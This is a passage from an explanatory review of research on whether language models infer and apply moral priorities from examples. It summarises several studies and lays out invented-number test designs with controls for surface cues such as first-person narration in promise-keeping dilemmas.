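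| Choices that changed | Priority stated | One example | Five or ten examples, whichever did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% | 13.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8% | 11.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 19.5% | 40.0% |

Adding examples beyond five had little effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. It helped Yi-1.5-34B, which rose from 12.5% to 17.4%, and hurt Qwen2-72B, which fell from 28.3% to 18.7%.

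A rough calculation shows how much of the gap could come from inference. It assumes that examples change a model's choice only when the model identifies the priority behind them, and that an identified priority works as well as a stated one. On these assumptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have identified the priority in 53% of cases (44.1 / 83.1), Llama 3 70B in 55%, and GPT-4o in 56%. With a single example, the three models would have identified it in only 15% to 27% of cases.

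These estimates may be too low for demonstrations like the user's, because the examples behind them left out the rejected action. An example would include the woman's decision to keep her brother's secret but not the option of urging him to confess, so the model would have to infer from the scenario what she had given up. The user's three cases about honesty show both options.

The measure also favors models that change their answers easily. Mistral-7B had the highest rate with a stated priority, 85.4%, but it also changed 21% of its choices when the researchers attached a bad outcome to its preferred action and a good one to the alternative. GPT-4o changed only 5.6%. The question also changed slightly, from what the model would recommend to what the person should do. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often a model abandons its choice when the new prompt supports that choice, which would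 be a useful baseline.

### Results for the four conflicts

When the prompt gave no priority, the models mostly chose truth over loyalty (93% of the time), the long term over the short term (84%) and the community over the individual (72%). These figures cover only the eleven models that answered most consistently, and only the dilemmas where a model gave the same answer to four versions of the question. The split between justice and mercy was 68% to 32%, but the paper is inconsistent about which value the models chose more often.

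The models' preference for truth over loyalty was the strongest of these preferences but among the easiest to override. When the prompt stated a priority between the two, the models followed it almost perfectly. When it stated a priority between the individual and the community, they followed it only about 60% of the time. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models strongly prefer the community, but an even stronger preference for truth didn't stop the models from following the prompt.

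Unclear dilemmas could also explain the difference. In the published example of a conflict between individual and community, a conservationist must decide whether to report illegal logging in a town that depends on the loggers for work. Keeping quiet helps the community, but reporting the logging protects endangered species, not anyone's individual rights. A model told to put the individual first could reasonably fail to identify reporting as the intended choice.

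The paper reports separate results for each conflict only when the priority is stated, so we can't tell whether some priorities are harder to convey through examples than others. The models it tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may infer more from the same examples.

### Recognizing the right answer and choosing it

A model can also fail to follow a priority that the prompt states. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish failures where the model cannot tell which answer fits the value from failures where it can tell but still chooses the other answer. They steered the models with instructions rather than demonstrations, so their experiment tests how models apply a value, not how they infer one.

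They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six cultural contrasts, such as accepting or questioning authority. Someone who disagrees with a team leader, for example, can defend her own view or defer to the leader's experience. The researchers put each question to the models in three ways:

- With no value in the prompt, to find the model's default.
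- With a description of one value and an instruction to answer according to it, to test steering.
- With the same description and a request to say which action expresses that value, to test recognition.

A model passed the steering or recognition test on a question only if it gave the right answer for both opposing values, so a model that always picked the same action could not pass.

The researchers then trained models to favor one side of a contrast, with a separate run for each side of the six contrasts. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 on questions not seen in training. The last column shows the results after they trained these models further on recognition questions alone.

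| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognizes the answer for both values | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both values when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The 50% comes from the design, since half of the runs trained the model towards each side. After recognition training, the models mostly kept the default from their one-sided training, but they could follow the opposing value again. So a strong prior preference doesn't have to prevent a model from following a priority that conflicts with it.

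Dierking and colleagues don't claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steering. The two kinds of question are worded almost identically, so practice on one may improve the other directly. Before training, a model could also follow a value without passing the recognition test. Llama 3.1 followed both values on 88% of questions but recognized both on only 76%, so on at least 12% it passed the supposedly harder test and failed the easier one. The gap was larger on political survey questions, where the untrained model followed both groups' positions on 46% and recognized them on 13%.

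The answer format also mattered. The researchers removed the options and asked the models to respond in their own words, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested value and 4 was neutral. When the instruction favored the untrained side, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before the one-sided training and 5.12 after. The trained models almost never chose the opposing action from a list, but on average they still argued for it in their written answers. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model's grasp of a value look worse than it is.

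This training was deliberately extreme, and developers don't normally train an assistant on only one side of a single contrast. But the result suggests a further problem with demonstrations. To learn "truth outranks comfort" from the user's verdicts, a model has to identify Option 2 as the honest one in all three cases. If it can't identify the honest option when the prompt describes honesty, it is unlikely to do so from examples without that description.

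### Asking for the rule in words

The user could also ask the model to write down the rule it infers from her verdicts. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) includes an early version of this task. Paid contributors wrote 12,000 short stories, each with a norm, a situation, a goal, two actions that achieve the goal (one that follows the norm and one that breaks it), and the consequences of each action. The researchers fine-tuned a model on these stories to write the norm that explains the difference between a given acceptable action and an unacceptable one.

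Human judges gave these norms an average relevance score of 0.71 out of 1, which rose to 0.74 when the model also saw the consequences. The model's norms were less varied and less specific than those people had written. A general norm can easily be relevant. "It's good to be honest" would explain all three of the user's verdicts, but it doesn't settle what to do when honesty hurts someone.

Emelin and colleagues also tested whether models could use a norm they were given. A classifier labeled actions as moral or immoral with 84% accuracy when it saw only the action and 92% when it also saw the norm. On test actions without the words that most often indicated the label, these figures fell to 79% and 88%. So some of its accuracy came from word cues, but seeing the norm helped on both sets.

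Writing an action that followed or broke a norm was harder than using the norm to label an action. Given a norm, a situation and a goal, another model had to write an action of the requested kind, and judges gave it an average score of 0.66. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash and James wants to tire out his dog. Asked for an acceptable action, the model wrote that James takes the dog on long walks, but didn't mention a leash. When the model wrote ten actions and the classifier picked the best, the score rose to 0.83.

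These systems are several generations old. Separate models also wrote the norms, classified the actions and wrote new actions, so we can't tell from the scores how often a single model would name a norm correctly and then ignore it.

### Better norms and better answers

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models. The norm writer reads a request and its cultural setting and writes down the norms that apply. The responder answers the request with those norms in its prompt. The researchers trained only the norm writer, so any change in the answers had to come from the text it supplied.

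They started from 610 cultural norms. For 340 of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three scenarios: one where nobody has acted yet, one where someone follows the norm, and one where someone breaks it. For the other 270, the training set includes only a scenario where someone breaks the norm. The norm writer had to recover the norm in every case, so it couldn't simply treat whatever people do in a scenario as what the norm requires.

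A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the written norms against reference norms on a scale from 0 to 1. It also checked the responder's answers to 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark. Coverage is the share of answers with at least one claim that matches the reference norm. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference norm, averaged over answers. The table shows norm writers of three sizes, all from the Qwen3.5 family, with the same 4-billion-parameter responder.

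| Norm writer | Score for its norms | Coverage of answers | Faithfulness of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| 4B, untrained | 0.616 | 75.4% | 47.3% |
| 4B, trained | 0.848 | 73.1% | 52.0% |
| 9B, untrained | 0.660 | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| 9B, trained | 0.828 | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| 27B, untrained | 0.724 | 80.5% | 52.1% |
| 27B, trained | 0.853 | 78.1% | 55.0% |

Putting norms in the prompt clearly changed the responder's answers, but better norms didn't always improve them. Training substantially raised the norm scores of the 4B and 27B writers, and faithfulness rose in each case, but coverage fell by more than two points. The mismatch may be partly because the norm scores in the table come from a separate set of scenarios, not from SafeWorld.

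Answers also score higher on coverage and faithfulness when they state the norm, so a responder could score well by repeating its prompt, even if the norm didn't affect the rest of its advice. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. On 2,315 questions about social knowledge, the trained 9B writer raised the responder's accuracy from 94.0% to 97.7%, though there was little room for improvement.

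Zhang and colleagues also provide a newer, looser comparison between showing and stating. On SafeWorld, the responder's coverage was 58.6% with three worked examples and 72.7% with norms from the untrained 9B writer. On another benchmark, CultureBank, the examples did better, scoring 77.8% against 67.7%. Unlike in *Right vs. Right*, the examples weren't meant to convey the same norms the other prompt stated, and the norms came from a larger model than the responder. The results therefore can't show how well a 2026 model infers a particular priority from cases.

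### Learning a usable rule from judged cases

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) instead built a system, COMETH, that learns a rule from people's moral judgments and then calculates its predictions from that rule. They collected judgments from 101 people on 300 scenarios covering six kinds of morally questionable action, such as stealing or lying for personal gain. About 17 people responded to each scenario with blame, support or a neutral answer.

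The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, such as "to steal", and the system groups scenarios that share an action.
2. Within each action, the system groups scenarios that received similar mixtures of blame, support and neutral answers. A new scenario joins the closest group if the difference between the two mixtures is below a set threshold, and otherwise starts a new group. Groups that become similar merge.
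3. A language model lists yes-or-no features that the scenarios in a group share and other scenarios lack, such as the presence of an armed attacker. The prompt asks for descriptions, not moral evaluations.
4. The system learns a weight for each feature. It uses these weights to assign a scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common judgment.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Ten of the 17 people who judged it supported him. The features give the scenario a score *s* for each of five groups, and the probability of group *i* is

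P(group *i*) = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*₅)).

The scores are 1.020, 0.437, −0.273, 0.740 and −1.685, which give the first group a probability of about 38% and the fourth, the next highest, 28%. The system correctly chose the first group, but its features left considerable doubt.

COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios on average. When Morlat and colleagues asked the same three language models for a judgment directly, they matched it in about 30%, no better than picking one of the three answers at random. But COMETH had the advantage of fitting its groups and weights to the participants' judgments, which direct prompting does not do. The fitted learners in the kidney study had a similar advantage over models without demonstrations. A fairer comparison would include some of the judged scenarios in the models' prompts. Prompt wording also mattered,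 since direct agreement for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 41% to 64%.

The advantage is that the user could read the rule and know that it produces the predictions. For euthanasia, the feature "explicit consent only" pushed scenarios towards a group that people mostly supported. If she set its weight to zero, she could calculate exactly which predictions would change. But the weights don't explain why people supported those cases, and surface cues can receive weight too. The farmer's features include "Rural barn". If the scenarios with barns happened to be the ones people supported, the system could learn to count a barn in the farmer's favor. The user would see the barn feature in the list and could remove it.

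### Does the verdict follow the rule?

A language model's verdicts may not follow the rule it writes. Suppose the user shows a model her three honesty cases and asks for the principle behind them, and it writes "Put truth before comfort." This is a natural description of the cases, but the model could produce it from general knowledge about how people explain such choices, while its verdicts still depended on the formal wording.

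She can check by comparing the model's answers in three separate conversations. In one, she asks it to name the principle behind her examples. In another, she states her priority in the prompt and asks it to judge the haircut case. In the last, she gives it only her examples and asks it to judge the same case.

| Names her priority | Haircut, priority stated | Haircut, examples only | Likely explanation |
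|---|---|---|---|
| yes | truth | truth | It may have inferred and applied the priority |
| no | truth | comfort | It can apply the priority but didn't infer it |
| yes | truth | comfort | It can name the priority but doesn't use it with the examples |
| yes | comfort | comfort | It has trouble applying the priority |

As before, she would also need to reverse the verdicts in her examples to detect a model that always leans towards truth.

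Having the model write the rule just before its verdict would make the rule more likely to affect the verdict, but wouldn't prove that it did. Stronger evidence would come from replacing "Put truth before comfort" with "Put comfort before truth", keeping the examples and the new case the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it stays the same across many cases, the written rule has little influence on it. If it changes, the model does use a written rule, though this doesn't show that the same rule guided its verdicts when it wrote nothing down.

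Even a rule that reliably controls the model's verdicts may not be the one she intended. For example, "Put truth before comfort, unless the truth would cause serious harm" also fits her three cases. She would learn more about when the model makes exceptions from its verdict on the widow's question than from a better-phrased rule.

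## How to test whether a principle carries over to new conflicts

The widow's question tests one exception to one rule. To find out whether a model can apply a principle elsewhere, the user needs many cases that differ from her examples in known ways. Suppose she now wants to teach the principle that people should keep a promise unless breaking it prevents serious harm.

She writes eight demonstrations. Four are emergencies from her own diary, so she tells them in the first person, and in each one the right choice was to break the promise. The other four are everyday temptations from stories about other people, and there the right choice was to keep it. Two of the eight read as follows:

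- I promised my sister a lift to the airport. On my way out, I found my neighbour unconscious on his steps. Verdict: break the promise.
- Dana promised her sister a lift to the airport. On her way out, a friend offered her a ticket to a match. Verdict: keep the promise.

The rule "break the promise if the story is told in the first person" fits all eight verdicts as well as her principle does. The narration is a surface cue, because the promise and the harm are the same whoever tells the story.

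### Crossing harm with narration

The user can separate the effect of harm from the effect of narration by writing every test case in four versions, with and without serious harm, each in the first and third person. The table gives invented rates at which a model might choose to break the promise after reading her demonstrations.

| Invented rates of "break" | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
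| Serious harm | 90% | 60% |
| No serious harm | 50% | 20% |

The effect of each feature is the difference between two averages:

effect of harm = (90 + 60)/2 − (50 + 20)/2 = 40 points,

effect of narration = (90 + 50)/2 − (60 + 20)/2 = 30 points.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested only separating cases. In this example, those are the third-person emergencies and the first-person temptations. The model follows the value in 60% of the emergencies and 50% of the temptations, so its DVGR is 0.55. But a model with a 10-point harm effect and no narration effect would also score 0.55, because the DVGR depends only on the difference between the two effects. All four cells are needed to distinguish a model that responds strongly to both features from one that barely responds to either.

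The four cells can also reveal a combined rule. "Break the promise if that prevents serious harm and the story says 'I'" fits the eight demonstrations too. A model that had learned this rule might break 90% of promises in first-person emergencies and 20% everywhere else. Harm and narration would each have an average effect of 35 points, and the DVGR would be 0.50, which looks like guessing. But harm would raise the rate by 70 points in first-person stories and not at all in third-person ones, so the user should also calculate the effect of harm separately for each kind of narration.

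With 100 cases per cell, random variation could shift either effect by about 10 points up or down. Using the same 100 stories in all four cells makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually persuasive emergency then appears in both narrations.

The wording of the question also matters. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found that people distinguish between whether an action violates a moral rule and whether it is wrong, all things considered. A model asked "Is it wrong to break this promise?" might say yes because breaking a promise violates a rule, even if it would advise breaking this one. "All things considered, is it right to keep the promise or to break it?" avoids this problem and works in both narrations. Asking "Should I?" only in the first-person stories would add another difference between the narrations, and Himmelreich found that GPT-4o often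 declined to answer that kind of question. The user should count refusals separately, not as answers in favor of keeping the promise.

### Other moral principles that fit

The two-by-two set separates harm from narration, but it doesn't separate the user's principle from other moral principles. One such principle is to do whatever has the best outcome overall. Another comes from Levine and colleagues (2024), who propose that people sometimes decide whether they may break a rule such as "keep your promises" by imagining a negotiation with the others affected. On this view, the user is allowed to leave her sister without a lift because her sister would agree to it if she knew about the neighbour.

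| Test case | User's principle | Best outcome | Other person's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She promised a lift, and a neighbour is unconscious | break | break | break |
| She promised Ann a concert ticket that Ben would enjoy much more, but Ann still wants it | keep | break | keep |
| She promised a friend lunch, a job interview comes up, and the friend would gladly wait | keep | break | break |
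| She promised a friend to tell no one that he has stopped taking his heart medicine | break | break | keep |

Experiments with people suggest that the best-outcome rule is the easier one to learn. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants faced 13 dilemmas and learned from how their choices turned out. They changed their approach more when weighing costs and benefits led to good results than when following moral rules did, probably because cost–benefit reasoning works the same way in every dilemma, whereas the relevant moral rule kept changing. If models are similar, the concert ticket is an important test.

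The lunch case may also make the user reconsider her principle. If she would happily postpone lunch for the interview, the principle needs another exception, and she should settle that before marking the model's answer wrong.

### New wording, settings and stakes

Test cases can differ from the demonstrations to several degrees, and a model can pass each kind without having learned the principle.

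| What is new | Example | How a model could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The neighbour "has collapsed" | By copying the verdict of the most similar demonstration |
| Setting | A guard who promised to stay at his gate smells gas in the school next door | By breaking promises whenever a story mentions danger |
| Stakes near the point where the verdict flips | The neighbour has a sprained ankle and can't get indoors | By already having a similar idea of what is serious |
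| Pair of values | A promise conflicts with sparing someone's feelings | By already preferring one of the values |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, give a reason to worry about copying, though they studied fine-tuning rather than few-shot prompts. In one experiment, they trained BERT, a small 2018 language model, to sort short texts by the broad moral concern behind them, such as fairness or authority. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both fall under authority, though they have little else in common.

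On two of the four moral tasks, BERT got nearly all of its training examples right but did clearly worse on new ones. Liu and colleagues then increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to as many as 210,000. Accuracy did not improve on one of their two moral datasets and improved only a little on the other, while accuracy at judging the sentiment of reviews kept rising. Part of this gap may come from the labels, because people can reasonably disagree about which moral concern a situation involves, and more training data would not remove that disagreement.

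They also fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, to write rules of thumb and moral judgments. For each new situation, they drew a random sample of training examples and gave each one a score:

score = similarity of the model's internal representations of the two situations × probability the model gives to the training example's own answer.

For 91% to 99.8% of the new situations, the model assigned higher probability to the answers of the higher-scoring half than to those of the lower-scoring half. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models generalize by relying on similar examples they have already learned well. But the score may exaggerate this reliance, because a common answer such as "you should" could be probable for both the training example and the new situation even if the two have nothing in common. Relying on similar examples is harmless if the model represents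 cases as similar when they share the morally relevant facts.

The user can test for copying with cases whose closest demonstration has the opposite verdict. If the woman on her way to the airport finds her neighbour watering his roses, she should keep her promise, although the story is nearly identical to the emergency demonstration, in which she should break it. The guard at his gate should break his promise, although his story resembles none of the eight demonstrations.

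Testing cases near the point where the verdict flips requires more demonstrations. Suppose people rate the harm in each story from 0 to 10, and all the promises are about equally important. If the user keeps her promises in temptations that score 0 to 2 and breaks them in emergencies that score 8 to 10, the verdict could flip anywhere between 2 and 8, so her demonstrations don't determine the right answer for a case that scores 5. She would have to add demonstrations near her own limit, such as one at 4 where she keeps the promise and one at 6 where she breaks it. Cases at 3 and 7 would then have right answers and still be fairly close to her limit.

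A stronger version of the test compares two users. A lenient user keeps promises when the harm is 2 and breaks them when it is 4, while a strict user keeps them at 6 and breaks them at 8. In a new case where the harm is 5, the model should break the promise if it has seen the lenient user's demonstrations and keep it if it has seen the strict user's. A model that applies its own fixed idea of serious harm would be right for at most one of the two users.

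### When a new pair of values has a right answer

The demonstrations imply an answer to some new conflicts but not others. Suppose the user keeps a friend's secret instead of answering a question candidly, which puts the promise above truth. In another demonstration, she tells a friend the truth about his short story, which puts truth above comfort. If her ranking is fixed, she also puts promises above comfort, even though she never showed that conflict. But her demonstrations imply nothing about promises and fairness, because fairness never appears in them. And if she had shown only that promises outrank both truth and comfort, the order of truth and comfort would be unknown.

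The inference can fail when values trade off against each other instead of having a fixed order. In a made-up example, each point of comfort counts 2.5 times as much as a point of promise-keeping or truthfulness.

| Conflict | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of 6 against truth of 4 | 6 against 4 | promise |
| Truth of 9 against comfort of 3 | 9 against 7.5 | truth |
| Promise of 6 against comfort of 3 | 6 against 7.5 | comfort |

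The person who gave these verdicts is consistent. Truth beat comfort only because more truth was at stake in that conflict than when truth conflicted with the promise. If truth worth 4 had also beaten comfort worth 3, a promise worth 6 would have to beat comfort worth 3 too.

Even matching the stakes doesn't help if the user's weights depend on context. She may take promises to her children more seriously than promises to colleagues, or care more about candour at work than at home. If she chose a promise over truth at home and truth over comfort at work, we couldn't be certain that she would choose a promise over comfort in either place.

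The safest approach is for the user to judge the new conflicts herself before the model sees them. She can leave out any she finds hard to decide, then check whether the demonstrations imply her verdicts on the rest. If they don't, a wrong answer from the model isn't evidence of poor learning.

### How people infer a rule from a few cases

People also have to choose among many rules that fit a few examples, and they often prefer a narrow one. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain some of the fine distinctions in people's moral rules with the size principle. If someone draws examples at random from the cases that a rule covers, then

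P(*n* examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)ⁿ.

Suppose one rule forbids causing damage and covers 10 kinds of case. A broader rule forbids causing or allowing damage and covers 20. If three examples all show someone causing damage, they are 2³ = 8 times as probable under the narrow rule. A learner who initially thought the rules equally likely would now give the narrow rule a probability of 0.89.

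In experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw violations in which someone's action caused an outcome. They extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent an outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for participants to generalize this way.

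In the invented calculation, one example only doubles the odds, so such quick learning suggests that people already expected the narrow rule. Ayars and Nichols consider whether this expectation is innate, but suggest that people acquire it because most rules they learn forbid actions, so they expect the next one to do the same. In either case, the participants' success reflects what they already expected as well as the example.

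In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) studied whom people think a rule applies to. In the study, 480 adults and 120 children saw members of one of two made-up groups break an unfamiliar rule. Adults and children aged 7 and 8 used the pattern of violations to judge whether the rule applied only to that group or to others too. Children aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the evidence. Overall, participants inferred broad rules more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference, so people don't always favor the narrowest rule that fits.

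The size principle also makes the combined rule about harm and first-person stories more worrying, because that rule covers fewer cases than the user's principle. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes the same problem in language learning, using three-syllable words that end in "di" and also repeat their first syllable. With 10 syllables to choose from, 100 three-syllable words end in "di", but only 10 of these also begin with a repetition, so a learner who follows the size principle will favor the rule that combines both patterns.

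A person reading the promise stories would probably reject the combined rule because narration seems irrelevant to morality, but a language model might not reject it. The size principle also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases a rule covers, which the user's diary entries are not.

### Controls

The four cells show how a model behaves after the demonstrations, but not why. The following comparisons rule out other explanations.

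| Comparison | What changes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | The model sees only the test case | The model already judged this way |
| Shuffled verdicts | The stories stay, and the verdicts move among them at random | The stories' subject or format caused the change |
| Contrasting principle | Someone with another principle judges the stories | The model has a fixed preference that matches the user's |
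| Principle stated | A sentence replaces the demonstrations | The model can't apply the principle at all |
| Fitted learner | A simple statistical model learns from the same cases | The demonstrations contain too little information |
| Several orders and paraphrases | The order or wording changes | The result depends on one version of the prompt |
| People | People read the same prompt | The task is unclear to everyone |

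When shuffling the verdicts, the user should keep four of each kind. There are 70 ways to assign them to the eight stories, including her original set. In 36 of these, two "break" verdicts go to emergencies and two to temptations, so the verdicts are not linked to harm or narration. She should use several of these 36, because the others would still teach the model to associate "break" with harm or with its absence.

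A good contrasting principle is harder to find. Reversing her eight verdicts would mean leaving the unconscious neighbour but skipping the airport lift to go to a match, and a model might treat these verdicts as mistakes. "Keep every promise" makes more sense, but it would give the same verdict in all eight cases, so a model could repeat the most common answer.

The user could instead write eight new stories, four like the one about the heart medicine and four like the one about the lunch. Under her principle, people should break the promise in the medicine stories and keep it in the lunch stories. Someone who breaks promises only with the other person's agreement would do the opposite. Every verdict reverses, but there are still four of each, and both sets of verdicts make moral sense. If the model's answers to new cases also reverse, a fixed preference can't explain them.

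The fitted learner, which did well on the kidney choices, would help here before the user runs any language model. Given harm ratings and a label for narration, it would show that either feature alone predicts all eight verdicts, so the user would know she needs better demonstrations.

Eight demonstrations have 40,320 possible orders, so she can test only a sample of perhaps 20, chosen so that each verdict comes last equally often. She should report both the average effects and how much they vary between orders.

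People should see the same prompt as the model and be able to answer that they can't tell. The test also needs a condition without demonstrations, because people can judge new cases in other ways. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, found that in unfamiliar circumstances people adopt rules that would have better consequences if everyone followed them. A person could reach the user's verdict this way without learning anything from her examples.

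Invented results show why these comparisons matter.

| Invented results, in points | Effect of harm | Effect of narration |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 40 | 0 |
| Eight confounded demonstrations | 40 | 30 |
| Shuffled verdicts | 40 | 0 |
| Six confounded and two separating demonstrations | 60 | 10 |
| Principle stated | 80 | 0 |

This model already showed the 40-point harm effect in the first table of rates before it was given any demonstrations, so the effect is not evidence that the model learned from them. The confounded demonstrations taught it only to respond to narration. Adding two cases that separated harm from narration raised the harm effect by 20 points, half as much as stating the principle did.

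### Adding separating cases one at a time

To measure how many separating cases a model needs, the user can replace her eight confounded demonstrations one at a time with cases where narration and the intended principle predict different verdicts. She might replace a first-person emergency with a third-person one, then a third-person temptation with a first-person one, and keep alternating. The narration rule fits seven of the eight verdicts after one replacement, six after two, and four after four, when narration no longer predicts the verdict.

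After each replacement, she measures both effects on the same new cases. She should decide in advance when the model has learned enough, for example when the harm effect is at least 90% as large as it is with the principle stated and the narration effect is too small to distinguish from zero. She also needs to repeat the series with different separating cases in different positions, because one vivid story at the end of the prompt could influence the model more than three duller ones in the middle.

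The ideal learner in the honesty example needed only two separating cases to become confident of the value. A model that needs six may have started with a strong bias toward the cue, or it may learn little from verdicts in general. To find out which, she could repeat the series with a cue the model is unlikely to be biased toward, such as whether the story happens on a Tuesday. If the model still needs six cases, the second explanation is more likely.

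The number of cases needed may also depend on how new the test cases are. Two separating cases might be enough for new wording but not for the case of the guard at his gate. A single figure would hide this difference, so the user should report one for each degree of novelty.

### Verdicts that should change

A model that has learned the principle should change its verdict when the relevant facts change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer changed the context of 302 dilemmas and gave them to 22 models. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

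- A consequence, such as that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- An emotional detail, such as the hostages' terrified screams.
- A relationship, such as "your family" in place of "a group of hostages".

Each model answered every version 60 times, across three forms of the question and both orders of the options. On average, consequences moved the models furthest towards breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, relationships shifted judgments by 12.2 points, emotional details by 10.5 and consequences by 8.3.

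A model could agree with people on the original dilemmas but respond differently to the changes, or the reverse. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but the sizes of its shifts on the emotional versions correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50% of the originals, but its correlation on the relationship versions was just 0.09. Good results on the original dilemmas therefore don't show that a model will respond to the right facts.

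For the user's principle, a shift in all three variations would be a bad sign. Extra harm should count in favor of breaking a promise. Screams should count only if they reveal that someone is suffering more, and a family tie shouldn't count at all, because her principle says nothing about who is at risk. (If she thinks it should count, she has left something out of the principle.)

The study offers little direct evidence about promises. Only 12 of its consequence variations, three of its emotional ones and three of its relationship ones concern the rule against breaking them. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes for comparison, so some of the shifts could come from adding any text at all. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards obeying the rule, and newer models from most companies leaned further that way. A recent model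 may therefore already favor keeping promises in close cases.

She can include the missing comparison by making two small changes to each story. In one version, the neighbour on the steps is asleep in the sun instead of unconscious. In another, he is still unconscious but his steps are wooden instead of stone. Her measure would be

sensitivity = share of verdicts that change with the relevant fact − share that change with the irrelevant fact.

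As an invented example, if 70% of verdicts changed when the neighbour was asleep and 8% changed when the steps were wooden, the sensitivity would be 62 percentage points. She should also check the direction of the changes, since only a change from "break" to "keep" is correct when the harm disappears.

### What internal evidence can add

Two models could give the same verdicts in all these tests for different reasons. Researchers can look for those reasons by copying part of a model's internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes. However, it is hard to know what the copied part responds to.

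Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied this problem in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their work is useful here mainly for its controls. They did not study few-shot learning. Some prompts included fixed example sentences, but they never varied the examples to teach different principles.

If part of a model affects how it completes "Mocking a crying child is morally", that part could be responding to moral content, to judgments of any kind, or to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues therefore compared moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, with pairs about other norms, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. They showed each pair with and without "morally". Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and the researchers kept 227.

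In each model, the researchers had already found ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) whose activity changed moral answers. These heads were about as important for the other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without it, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads' output reduced the model's preference for the better action by about a fifth to a quarter.

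Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns of internal activity that a separate program learns to identify. Many features that had seemed to track moral content mostly tracked the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a moral case, and hardly at all to moral cases without the word. But the models did have information about which kind of norm was involved. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they favored the same category as people in 81% to 92% of cases.

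An experimenter could adapt these methods to the promise stories. The medicine and lunch demonstrations are especially suitable because the sets for the harm principle and the agreement principle use the same stories and differ only in their verdicts. The experimenter could run the same new case after each set, copy the output of one attention head from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. If it changes, that head carries information the model drew from the verdicts.

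She would still need to show that what these heads carry is the principle. Some might carry only the last verdict in the prompt, or respond to any change in the verdicts. So she should repeat the search twice, once with etiquette stories in the same format and once with demonstrations in which narration alone decides the verdict. If the same heads were equally important in all three searches, they would be part of how the model uses examples in general, and finding them would not be evidence that it had learned anything about promises.

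She should also locate the heads on one set of stories and test them on another. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues found that 210 of 512 heads had a significantly larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. But the heads with the largest share will differ somewhat between any two sets of pairs. When they chose heads on half of the new moral pairs, with "morally" in the prompt, those heads favored the other half by a ratio of only 1.04. Heads chosen in the same way on pairs about other norms favored other pairs of that type by 1.01. In the promise experiment, choosing and testing heads on the same eight stories could easily lead her to mistake such selection effects for a principle.

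The answer format may also matter. When the models chose between two actions labeled A and B, only six or seven of the 14 were affected more by removing the located heads than by removing any of 20 random sets of ten heads. The parts a model uses to complete "is wrong" may therefore differ from those it uses to choose between keeping and breaking a promise, so the experimenter should search for them with the same question she uses in her behavioral test.
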